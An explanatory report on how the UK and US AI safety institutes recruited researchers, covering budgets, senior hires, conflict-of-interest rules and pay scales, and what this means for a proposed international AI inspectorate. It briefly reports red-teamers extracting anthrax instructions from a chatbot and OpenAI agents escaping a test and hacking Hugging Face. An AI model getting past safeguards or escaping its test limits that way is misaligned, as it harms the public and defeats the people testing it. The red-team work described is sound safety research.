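# How national AI safety institutes recruited researchers, and what it shows for an international AI inspectorate

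## The institutes, their staff and the inspectorate they are compared with

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without legal power to demand access to the models. Britain and the United States set up the first two in 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies, according to a May 2026 New York Times story, published in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institutes study frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The people who know these models best mostly work for the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies, known as frontier labs, pay far more than a civil service.

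Several researchers have proposed an international AI inspectorate, a body answerable to many states that would check whether developers and governments keep an agreement on frontier AI. It would have to recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the national AI safety institutes, so the way they hired matters for the inspectorate too. Most of the evidence on how to recruit from that pool comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

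### What the staff do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023, gives the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An evaluation here is a thorough test of a property that affects a system's safety. The department expected the first evaluations to cover AI assistance with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons, effects on society, how well safeguards withstand deliberate attack, and loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The AI Security Institute now also lists research on alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend) and control (how to oversee systems that may not).

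Much of this work consists of attacking AI systems. The New York Times reporter watched four of the British institute's researchers ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and eventually they got the instructions. The same red team (a group that simulates attacks to find weaknesses) broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team gives its results to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

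If the testers in a test like this are not very good at drawing out what a model can do, the model looks harmless, and a reader of the results cannot tell whether it is safe or was poorly tested. The founding paper calls this the "evaluation-capability gap" and made it a research topic from the start. It is the main reason an institute wants people who have broken frontier models before. An institute also wants people who have trained such models, because some dangerous abilities show up only after further training, and research on alignment or control means altering models as well as questioning them.

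AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person prompting each one, have made evaluation harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older methods looked only at the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right result and still make a huge mistake along the way, so somebody has to examine the whole run or build software that does.

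The department argued in 2023 that a government could not simply rely on the companies' own tests, because most evaluations took place inside the companies and nobody outside could verify the results. It added that tests involving national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

### Names and dates

The British body began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference to mark a focus on risks with security implications, as the trade association ADS reported in *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Computer Weekly reported that peers were worried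 about what would happen while the department's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, was being set up.

The American body also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out CAISI's tasks.

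The centre got its third name at the end of September 2026. After a White House lunch with AI executives, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre's careers page, which NIST updated on 30 September, already uses the name CAISSI.

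The centre's work has changed less than its names. In 2025 FedScoop judged, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, that the centre's primary role was more or less the same as before. The current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Staff, money and powers

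Published headcounts for UK AISI differ by a factor of two. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026. In June, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for a new director, described an organisation of approximately 200 staff, with over 100 technical staff. The newspaper's figure probably covers only researchers and engineers, since the institute is unlikely to have doubled in a month, and its website also gives "100+ technical staff" and mentions its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The advertisement is the better source for the total because it was written to inform applicants about the organisation they would help lead.

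The two figures for the institute's budget appear to describe the same funding. The institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The £240 million figure comes from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* report lists it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, and Highways Magazine gives the period of that £2 billion as 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, which is close to £66 million, though the gap of £6 million a year has no obvious explanation. An opinion piece in Mint cited both £240 million "in 2025" and an annual budget of about £66 million, which a reader could easily take for separate sums.

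The £360 million in the New York Times story is probably a running total since 2023. On that reading, the institute and the taskforce before it received about £120 million of it up to the spring of 2026, or about £40 million a year, which is plausible for a body that was still growing. The total also equals £240 million plus the further £120 million that the government announced for the institute in October 2026, but the story came out five months before that announcement.

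Neither HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) nor the summary of the Budget in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives a period for the new £120 million. The money would add nearly half to the annual budget if spread over four years and almost triple it if spent in one, so it is safest to leave it out of any annual figure for now.

The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press described in November 2026 as about one-eighth of the British budget. At the exchange rate that the New York Times used, Britain's £66 million is $88 million, or nearly nine times the American budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, has said that it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would be slightly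 more than Britain spends now.

In *Careers at CAISSI*, NIST describes six teams at the centre: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. It calls the teams small but gives no headcount for the centre, and it marks all six as not hiring.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 for an unstated period | $10 million |
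| Total staff | About 200 (June 2026) | No figure on NIST's careers page; six small teams |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (June 2026) | No figure on NIST's careers page |
| Legal powers | Not a regulator; no responsibility for decisions to release a model | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified evaluations |
| Access to unreleased models | By the developer's consent | By the developer's consent |

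Dividing the budget by the headcount would give a poor estimate of what UK AISI spends on each person. The institute funds outside researchers as well as its own. According to the director advertisement, one programme, the Alignment Project, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its annual funding.

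### What inspectors would do

No international AI inspectorate exists, and the published proposals differ widely in what they would require of its staff. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Its staff would judge whether a country's oversight of its developers meets an international standard, which is closer to auditing a regulator than to testing a model.

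*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a much more technical system. Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) held in their memory, and the developer would keep records of each training run. An inspector would later retrieve the snapshots and check that the declared run could have produced them. Someone would also have to track the supply of chips, so that nobody could train a model on an unrecorded stock.

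*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways of detecting an unauthorised training run or a secret data centre. Some, such as satellite images and the monitoring of energy use, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others send inspectors into data centres, chip factories and the offices of AI developers.

Only part of this work resembles what the institutes do now. To judge whether a training record is genuine, an inspectorate would want people who have trained large models and know what a real record looks like, including its odd failures. If an agreement limited models' capabilities, the inspectorate would also need red teams. Counting chips and checking hardware for tampering require different skills, and an excellent red-teamer could be unable to do either.

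### Testing by consent and inspecting a suspect

The New York Times story described UK AISI as partly a mix of "weapons inspectors", public health researchers and code breakers. That is a fair description of the skills involved, but weapons inspectors get access because an agreement requires the other side to grant it, whereas UK AISI tests an unreleased model because the developer has chosen to share it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. This reflects well on its staff, but they had access because Anthropic chose to grant it.

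Consent also affects what testers can assume. A company that invites them may limit what they see, and it would surely like a good result, but it gains little by supplying a fake model. A company or state that has broken an agreement might substitute a weaker model for the real one, falsify a training record, or leave a data centre off its declaration. An inspector therefore has to establish whether the model is the real one and whether anything else has been hidden before evaluations like the institutes' can mean much. The institutes have little experience of doing this.

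The distinction is less clear for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and test without permission. CAISSI, under its previous name, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June 2026. The UK government promised in a statement to Parliament in February 2025 that its institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Testing a closed model can require the developer's permission, especially before release.

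British politicians have begun to doubt whether relying on AI companies' consent is enough. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. The autumn Budget put £40 million into a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents, which is a step towards inspection, though within one country.

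So far, countries only cooperate with one another. UK AISI coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has agreements with the American and Singaporean bodies, as a minister told the House of Lords in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The American body, CAISI, might not readily support an inspectorate, since one of its official tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

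### The kinds of record

Job advertisements are the most concrete evidence on recruitment. They state the duties, the pay on offer and the nationality rules at a given date, and sometimes the size of the organisation. They do not show who applied or whether the post was filled well. The surviving advertisements are also a patchy sample, because others have been taken down. The one for the UK director carried a notice that it would no longer be available once the job had closed.

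Unlike job advertisements, the appointment records of the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service, can show that a department appointed someone without open competition and under which rule. They do not show what the person earned before or which other candidates the department considered.

Official statements are informative about remits, dates and money, but much less so about difficulties. When a peer asked in March 2026 what the government was doing to strengthen UK AISI's capacity and resources, the minister gave no figure for staff or budget. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Undated web pages need particular care. The institute's "About" page names Adam Beaumont as interim director, but by the end of November 2026 its directors were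 de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The press is often the only source on departures and quarrels, and it tends to rely on a few unnamed people. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeated a story from The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. Such accounts may well be right, but outsiders have little to check them against. The largest gap in all these records is that they contain almost nothing about researchers who considered a government salary and stayed at a frontier lab.

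## Attracting researchers and leaders from frontier labs

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 as chair of what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British department behind it employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD that April to join. In the taskforce's second progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading researchers to work for the government. Their pay had risen sharply, and the AI companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. Hogarth conceded that the taskforce couldn't match that pay but said it could "compete on mission."

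The taskforce's mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Researchers who liked the idea could still doubt that a government office would have the models, computing power or colleagues for serious work, so the taskforce had to offer those too.

### How the British team grew

Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of frontier AI research experience. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at over 50 years after eleven weeks, and the second put it at 150 seven weeks later. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, gave 168 years and, for the first time, a headcount. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave only the headcount. The latest figure in the table comes from the institute's *About* page.

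| Date | Years of experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | Over 50 | Not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | Not given |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |
| November 2026 | Not given | Over 100 |

Total years of experience is an imprecise measure, because one professor can add as much to it as several recent graduates, and the reports never define frontier experience. The September 2023 recruits had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, but also at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which do not train frontier models. If the 168 years and the 23 researchers refer to the same people, they averaged about seven years of experience, so this was not a team of beginners.

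Growth on this measure slowed after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The team gained 100 years of experience in the seven weeks before the summit and 18 between November and January. Hogarth wrote that the institute had used the time to consolidate the team. Two senior people also left in that period. David Krueger, a Cambridge machine learning researcher, went back to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, left to concentrate partly on other projects.

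The first recruits came through fairly informal channels. The taskforce used an online form for expressions of interest and advertised for engineers on LinkedIn. Word of mouth also helped. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth reported that AI researchers there had been telling their contacts to join. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit such people without asking them to move to London.

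### What the institutes offered instead of money

Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the British institute, has given the fullest public account of why a senior researcher would make the move. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help developers coordinate. He also thought he would make more difference at the institute than in a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

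Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside a lab speeds up AI progress too, and although he thought the benefits often outweighed this, living with that argument day to day made him uneasy. He told TIME that labs cannot easily put safety above economic pressure even if they want to.

These reasons would persuade someone who already worries about advanced AI but would do little for an equally skilled engineer who does not, so recruiting people through the mission probably reaches only some of the qualified candidates. Irving's essay was also a recruitment piece, published on the institute's website and ending with an invitation to apply.

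Access to unreleased models was the most distinctive practical offer. Several large AI companies promised the taskforce early access to their models in June 2023, and by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page still lists pre-release access to several frontier models among the benefits of working there.

This benefit became less secure in September 2026. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although American bodies had it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported later that month that the White House had asked both companies to withhold other new models from foreign partners until American authorities had tested them. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before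 its release, so access had not ended. But a recruit who joins to study unreleased models now depends on the companies' goodwill and, if the report is right, on another government's policy.

The taskforce tried early on to fix its shortage of computing power. Researchers in companies had long had far more of it than those in universities and government, and some safety experiments are impossible without it. The taskforce helped to set up Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with thousands of specialised chips. Even so, Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that some research remains easier inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the inner workings of the newest models or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at the largest scale.

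The institute also offers its researchers the chance to publish and to pursue research ideas "without product pressure". It has released Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use. Researchers have less freedom to publish results. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung explained that the institute could not release all its findings because they often contain sensitive material. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, says that strict non-disclosure agreements bind the staff. A researcher can therefore expect to publish methods more easily than findings about a particular model's dangerous abilities.

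The American centre, by contrast, had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and members of Congress had been asking why since August. For a scientist who may want to return to a university or a lab, years without publications are a real drawback on top of the lower salary.

Influence on government is probably the benefit companies would find hardest to match. Within days of starting, Irving helped with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that 16 AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI in October 2023, was advising the prime minister less than two years later. Most staff will never have that kind of access, but ambitious researchers can see that it is possible.

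### The senior hires

The table lists the senior researchers introduced in the British progress reports, one later British hire, and Paul Christiano in the United States. It lists the employer each person came from separately from any earlier work at a frontier lab, because institutes and newspapers often conflate the two.

| Person | Role and date | Came from | Earlier links to frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
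| Yarin Gal | Research director, UK, September 2023 | University of Oxford, where he kept his post | None given |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research programme, UK, September 2023 | University of Cambridge | None given |
| Jade Leung | Joined UK taskforce October 2023; chief technology officer by May 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director, UK, October 2023 | Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | None given; earlier at Twitter |
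| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, UK, announced February 2024 | Google DeepMind | OpenAI, Google Brain |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director, UK, announced February 2024 | University of Oxford | Long collaboration with DeepMind |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US, April 2024 | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | OpenAI |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director, UK, in post by November 2026 | Not stated | Google DeepMind |

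Leung had led OpenAI's work on governance, which covered regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for future systems. Her value to the institute therefore lay in policy expertise rather than experience of training large models. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) says that she left OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer, but the institute's own report shows that she took that post some months after arriving. In September 2026 she gave up her full-time posts and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*).

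Irving had the deeper technical background. He had helped lead a team at Google Brain that used neural networks to prove theorems, then led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started work in April 2024. He attributed the gap mostly to family travel and a mathematical side project rather than government paperwork. He became chief scientist, and in May 2026 he announced that he would leave.

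Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, joined the institute to lead research on AI's effects on society. He had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, so he knew a frontier lab well without coming from one. The institute still lists him as both a research director and the head of his Oxford laboratory. Being able to keep a university post may matter as much to a scientist like him as anything else the institute offers.

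Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, but by 2023 he had left and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. He also sat on the British taskforce's advisory board before he joined the American institute, so the same small group of people was helping both governments at the start. A later American attempt to appoint Collin Burns as leader ended within days in April 2026.

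### Whether well-known scientists attracted others

Hogarth plainly believed that prominent researchers attracted others. He recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted whether the taskforce would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". When Irving did join, Hogarth used the news to recruit, inviting readers who wanted to work with him, Leung, Summerfield and Gal to apply. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, similarly told UKTN (2024) that Britain could lead in AI safety only by attracting the best people to its institutions.

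The theory is plausible, since Hogarth had said that prestige and learning were among the things that drew researchers to the labs, and younger scientists often choose a job for the people who will train them. But the dates do not support a strong claim about Irving. The institute already had 23 technical researchers when it announced his appointment, and it passed 30 within weeks of his first day. The team's total experience had also tripled by the time the taskforce announced Leung's arrival, so her arrival was at least partly a result of that growth.

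The senior hires may have helped the institute later grow to over 100 technical staff, but its funding and reputation were also growing over those years. Application numbers from before and after each appointment, or a survey of recruits, would help separate these causes, but the progress reports contain neither.

There is better evidence that Irving changed what the institute hired people to do. By his own account, it set up a team for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) shortly after he joined, and later split it into several teams. When he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if someone else already had evaluations covered. Staff asked for his ideas, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. A senior researcher can therefore lead an institute to create posts in a new field, whether or not their reputation attracts applicants.

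### How many came from frontier labs

Of the six British hires announced between September 2023 and February 2024, Leung and Irving came directly from frontier labs, three came from universities and one came from a nonprofit. The proportion from labs is a poor guide to the rest of the staff, because the progress reports named people who were prominent, and working at a well-known lab makes a person more prominent.

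No public record supports an estimate of how many of the AI Security Institute's staff came from frontier labs. The institute's *About* page says that its technical staff have experience from industry, academic and nonprofit labs. Mint adds that some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the New York Times story of May 2026 mentions British intelligence agencies. None of these descriptions gives numbers, and Mint's would be true even if only one person had come from each company. They also don't show how recently or for how long people worked at the labs.

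Unlike its leading scientists, the institute's directors have had backgrounds in government. The first, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office. Adam Beaumont, interim director in 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and his successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised the prime minister on AI. Hogarth, chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote in 2023 that building the civil service team had been as important as building the technical one. Scientists from the labs therefore did not have to learn on their own how to get things done in government.

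### Favouring old employers, or thinking like them

A body that tests the labs' products risks bias when it hires their former staff. A former OpenAI employee may go easy on old friends, hope to return to the company, or still own shares in it. Even one with no such ties may have absorbed the company's assumptions about which dangers are serious and what counts as an adequate defence.

The institute's published work shows little sign of crude favouritism. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to the New York Times, and its red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot while Leung was the institute's chief technology officer. This is only moderately reassuring, because a company that invites testers generally wants to hear about faults it can fix, so reporting one does it no great harm. A finding that could stop the release of a valuable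 model would be a harder test of the institute's impartiality, but the institute is not responsible for release decisions. It also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot compare how it treats different companies.

Irving himself provides stronger evidence for a shared outlook. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the technical safety research he valued was best done inside companies. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thought company safety teams tended to pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of culture and groupthink. An institute that recruited mainly from those teams could easily inherit the same narrow range. It is mildly encouraging that Irving changed his mind after leaving, but he is only one person, and unusually reflective.

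The staff's shared views may also be unfavourable to the companies. Mint reports that employees privately worry about new AI systems and that many want more government intervention. This would be unsurprising, since the institute appeals to its mission when recruiting and hires from AI safety organisations. A developer that received a bad report could complain that the testers were convinced of the danger before they started, and hiring fewer people from labs would not answer that complaint.

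The usual defence of hiring from labs is that nobody else has the knowledge. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in May 2023 that no one in government could get AI oversight right. The taskforce quoted him in its first report to argue for recruiting from outside government.

The strength of this defence depends on the job. Xander Davies, who leads the red team that broke OpenAI's safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. Universities and nonprofits can evidently supply people who are very good at attacking models or measuring their effects on society. They can teach much less about how companies train their largest models, because the companies keep their methods secret and, according to the New York Times, do not explain them even to the institute's researchers. An institute that needs this knowledge must rely heavily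 on people who have worked in a lab. An international inspectorate that checked training records would need more of these people than UK AISI does, so the objection would apply to it more strongly.

### Declarations, share sales and recusal

The taskforce's first report said all appointments would follow the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's normal conflict-of-interest policy. The department published much more detail about the taskforce's chair in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Hogarth had invested early in several AI companies, including Anthropic, and needed an agreement with the department's most senior civil servant before he could oversee the testing of their models.

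The first step was disclosure. Board members of British public bodies must declare any interests, their own or those of close family, that could conflict or appear to conflict with their duties. The department then identified four companies among Hogarth's investments that fell within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI.

Hogarth sold his shares in the first three. He kept the Stability AI shares but arranged not to gain personally from them. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered outside the taskforce's scope. That sale was sensible, since Faculty was one of the taskforce's partner organisations by October 2023.

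The agreement also fixed the price of the chair's shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he would gain nothing from later events, however long the sale took. Otherwise, a chair who sold a year later could profit from a rise that his own decisions, or information from inside government, had helped him to predict.

In Anthropic's case this proved very expensive. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it was approaching a possible valuation of $900 billion, 225 times as much. The size of Hogarth's stake is not public, but a stake worth $100,000 at the lower valuation could have grown to $22.5 million, before dilution from Anthropic's later fundraising. Hogarth told the New York Times that he had a mortgage and that the choice had not been trivial, but he thought it was the right one.

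The other conditions covered conflicts that a sale could not remove. Hogarth had to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and could not pass non-public information to outside interests. He remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. He also gave up any direct economic interest in those companies, with an exception for a small passive holding through a collective fund.

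These financial rules are strong, although they left Hogarth with an active career in technology investment. They would be harder to apply to a team of researchers. A lab employee may hold much of their savings in private company shares that are hard to sell quickly, and a price fixed on the first day of the new job could cost them far more than the cut in salary. No declaration like Hogarth's seems to have been published for the institute's research staff, so it is unclear how many have faced this choice or how many candidates it has put off.

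Recusal also works less well for staff below the leadership. An institute can carry on when its chair leaves the room during a procurement decision, but if former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff all stood aside from testing their old employers' models, it would lose their knowledge where it was most useful. A workable compromise would be to let them design and advise on such tests while someone without the connection approves the findings, which requires enough senior people from elsewhere.

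## Setting pay against industry offers

Government pay rules limit what an institute can offer researchers. UK AISI gets around much of this limit with a technical allowance that raises a civil service salary by 59 to 96 per cent. The American centre has a more flexible pay system than most federal agencies, but federal law caps its salaries at $197,200.

### How the British institute builds a salary

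The institute places each candidate at one of five levels, based on the role's scope and the candidate's experience. The level sets the base salary, and the institute then adds a technical allowance for scarce technical skills to reach the total it wants to offer. At Levels 3 to 6, the total can vary by £10,000, all of it due to the allowance.

This method needs an exception from the government's Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT) pay framework, which departments normally use to pay digital specialists. The institute keeps its research posts outside the framework because they require deep expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. That reason would not apply to most government software developers, so the exception is fairly narrow.

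The table gives the pay scale from the *Expression of Interest* that the AI Security Institute had online in late November 2026 for its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. The last column applies the employer pension rate of 28.97% to the base salary.

| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | About £11,800 |
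| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | About £14,100 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | About £18,300 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | About £22,200 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 | About £22,200 |

The institute writes that "most offers" fall within this scale, so a few may fall outside it. Levels 6 and 7 share a base salary, probably because both correspond to the same civil service grade. A researcher who moves from Level 6 to Level 7 therefore earns £10,000 to £20,000 more, with no increase in pension.

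*Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute's careers page, says that the allowance is paid with the rest of the salary and that staff can spend it as they like, although the word "allowance" could make a candidate think of expenses. For paying rent or a mortgage, a Level 7 salary is therefore £145,000.

### What the allowance does to the pension

The pension is different, because the department contributes only on base salary. At Level 7 it pays 28.97% of £76,475, or about £22,200 a year. If it contributed on the full £145,000, it would pay about £42,000. Splitting pay into base and allowance therefore costs a top researcher nearly £20,000 a year in pension contributions.

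Even the smaller contribution is generous, and it brings the value of a Level 7 package to about £167,000. But the contribution is what the department pays to support alpha, the main civil service pension scheme, which pays a pension based on earnings and length of service. A researcher who leaves after two years therefore doesn't take away a pot of £44,000.

Staff who would rather build up a pension pot can choose a partnership pension account. In 2024–25 the employer paid between 8% and 14.75% into these accounts, depending on the employee's age, and matched employee contributions up to a further 3%, according to the *Accountability report* (2025) from DSIT, the institute's parent department at the time. On a Level 7 base salary, the employer would pay at most about £13,600 a year at those rates. That is less than it pays into the main scheme, though the account may suit someone who plans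 to return to a lab.

### A frozen total

The AI Security Institute has changed the mix of base pay and allowance several times without changing the total. In the next table, the 2025 figures come from its advertisement for a research lead, and the August 2026 figures come from its *Expression of Interest* for researchers on controls and forensics for AI agents. The pension column uses the 2026 contribution rate throughout to allow comparison.

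| Level 7 | Base | Technical allowance | Total | Pension contribution at 28.97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 | About £19,900 |
| August 2026 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | About £21,600 |
| November 2026 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 | About £22,200 |

The Level 7 base rose by £7,705 between the first and last of these tables, and the allowance fell by the same amount, so the total didn't change. The totals at the other levels didn't change either. Between August and November 2026 every base rose by about 2.5%, which looks like an annual civil service pay award. Because the allowances fell to match, the institute's researchers gained only a slightly larger pension contribution from a rise that would have increased an ordinary official's take-home pay.

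The allowance made up more than half of a Level 7 salary in 2025 and 47 per cent by November 2026. If the institute keeps the total at £145,000, each further pay award will shrink the allowance and make the salary more like an ordinary senior official's. Inflation also reduces what the total can buy. The institute may have kept the total unchanged because it could fill its posts at that salary or because it lacked permission to pay more, and the tables are consistent with either explanation.

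The director's pay is structured differently. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute offered £100,000 to £162,500 for the post, plus a pension contribution of 28.97% of the whole salary, or £28,970 on £100,000. A director at the bottom of the range would earn £45,000 less than a Level 7 researcher but receive about £7,000 more in pension contributions.

Civil service bodies are rarely willing to pay their scientists more than their director. The top of the director's range is only £17,500 above Level 7, so a rise larger than that would put senior researchers above any salary the director could receive. This may be one reason the total has not changed.

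### Federal pay at the American centre

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. But the American centre is part of NIST, which has had its own pay system since 1987. NIST groups similar occupations into career paths and divides each path into a few broad pay bands. Managers can start some recruits higher in a band, and NIST can reward good performance with a bonus, a rise in base pay or both.

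In December 2025 the centre advertised a job for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco, paying $120,579 to $195,200 (in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*). Two months later the pay range for a post on its frontier assessment team was $121,785 to $197,200, according to a copy of NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The increase of about 1% matches that year's general federal pay rise.

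Each range covers two pay bands. For the frontier assessment post, the lower band required a year of work showing a technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering. The higher band required advanced expertise and experience designing research or systems and leading technical teams. A senior researcher from a frontier lab would probably qualify for the higher band and start near the top of it.

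Federal law sets that limit by capping these salaries at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior government appointees. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, names the legal provision in its *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026). NIST's flexible bands let a manager reach the cap sooner, but not exceed it.

The cap matters most in San Francisco. Federal employees receive a locality payment that depends on where they work. It adds 46.34% to basic pay in San Francisco, according to NIST's *2026 SF Pay Chart* (2026), and 33.94% in Washington, according to NIST's *2026 DCB Pay Chart* (2026). Both charts stop at $197,200, so a senior researcher who has reached the cap gets nothing extra for working in San Francisco, even though it is more expensive and is where government recruiters are closest to the labs.

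A Level 7 salary is worth about $193,000 at the exchange rate the New York Times used in its story about the British institute. The two governments therefore set almost the same maximum pay for a researcher, though in very different ways. The British institute gives at least 25 days of holiday a year, compared with the 13 that a new federal employee earns.

### American pay powers on paper

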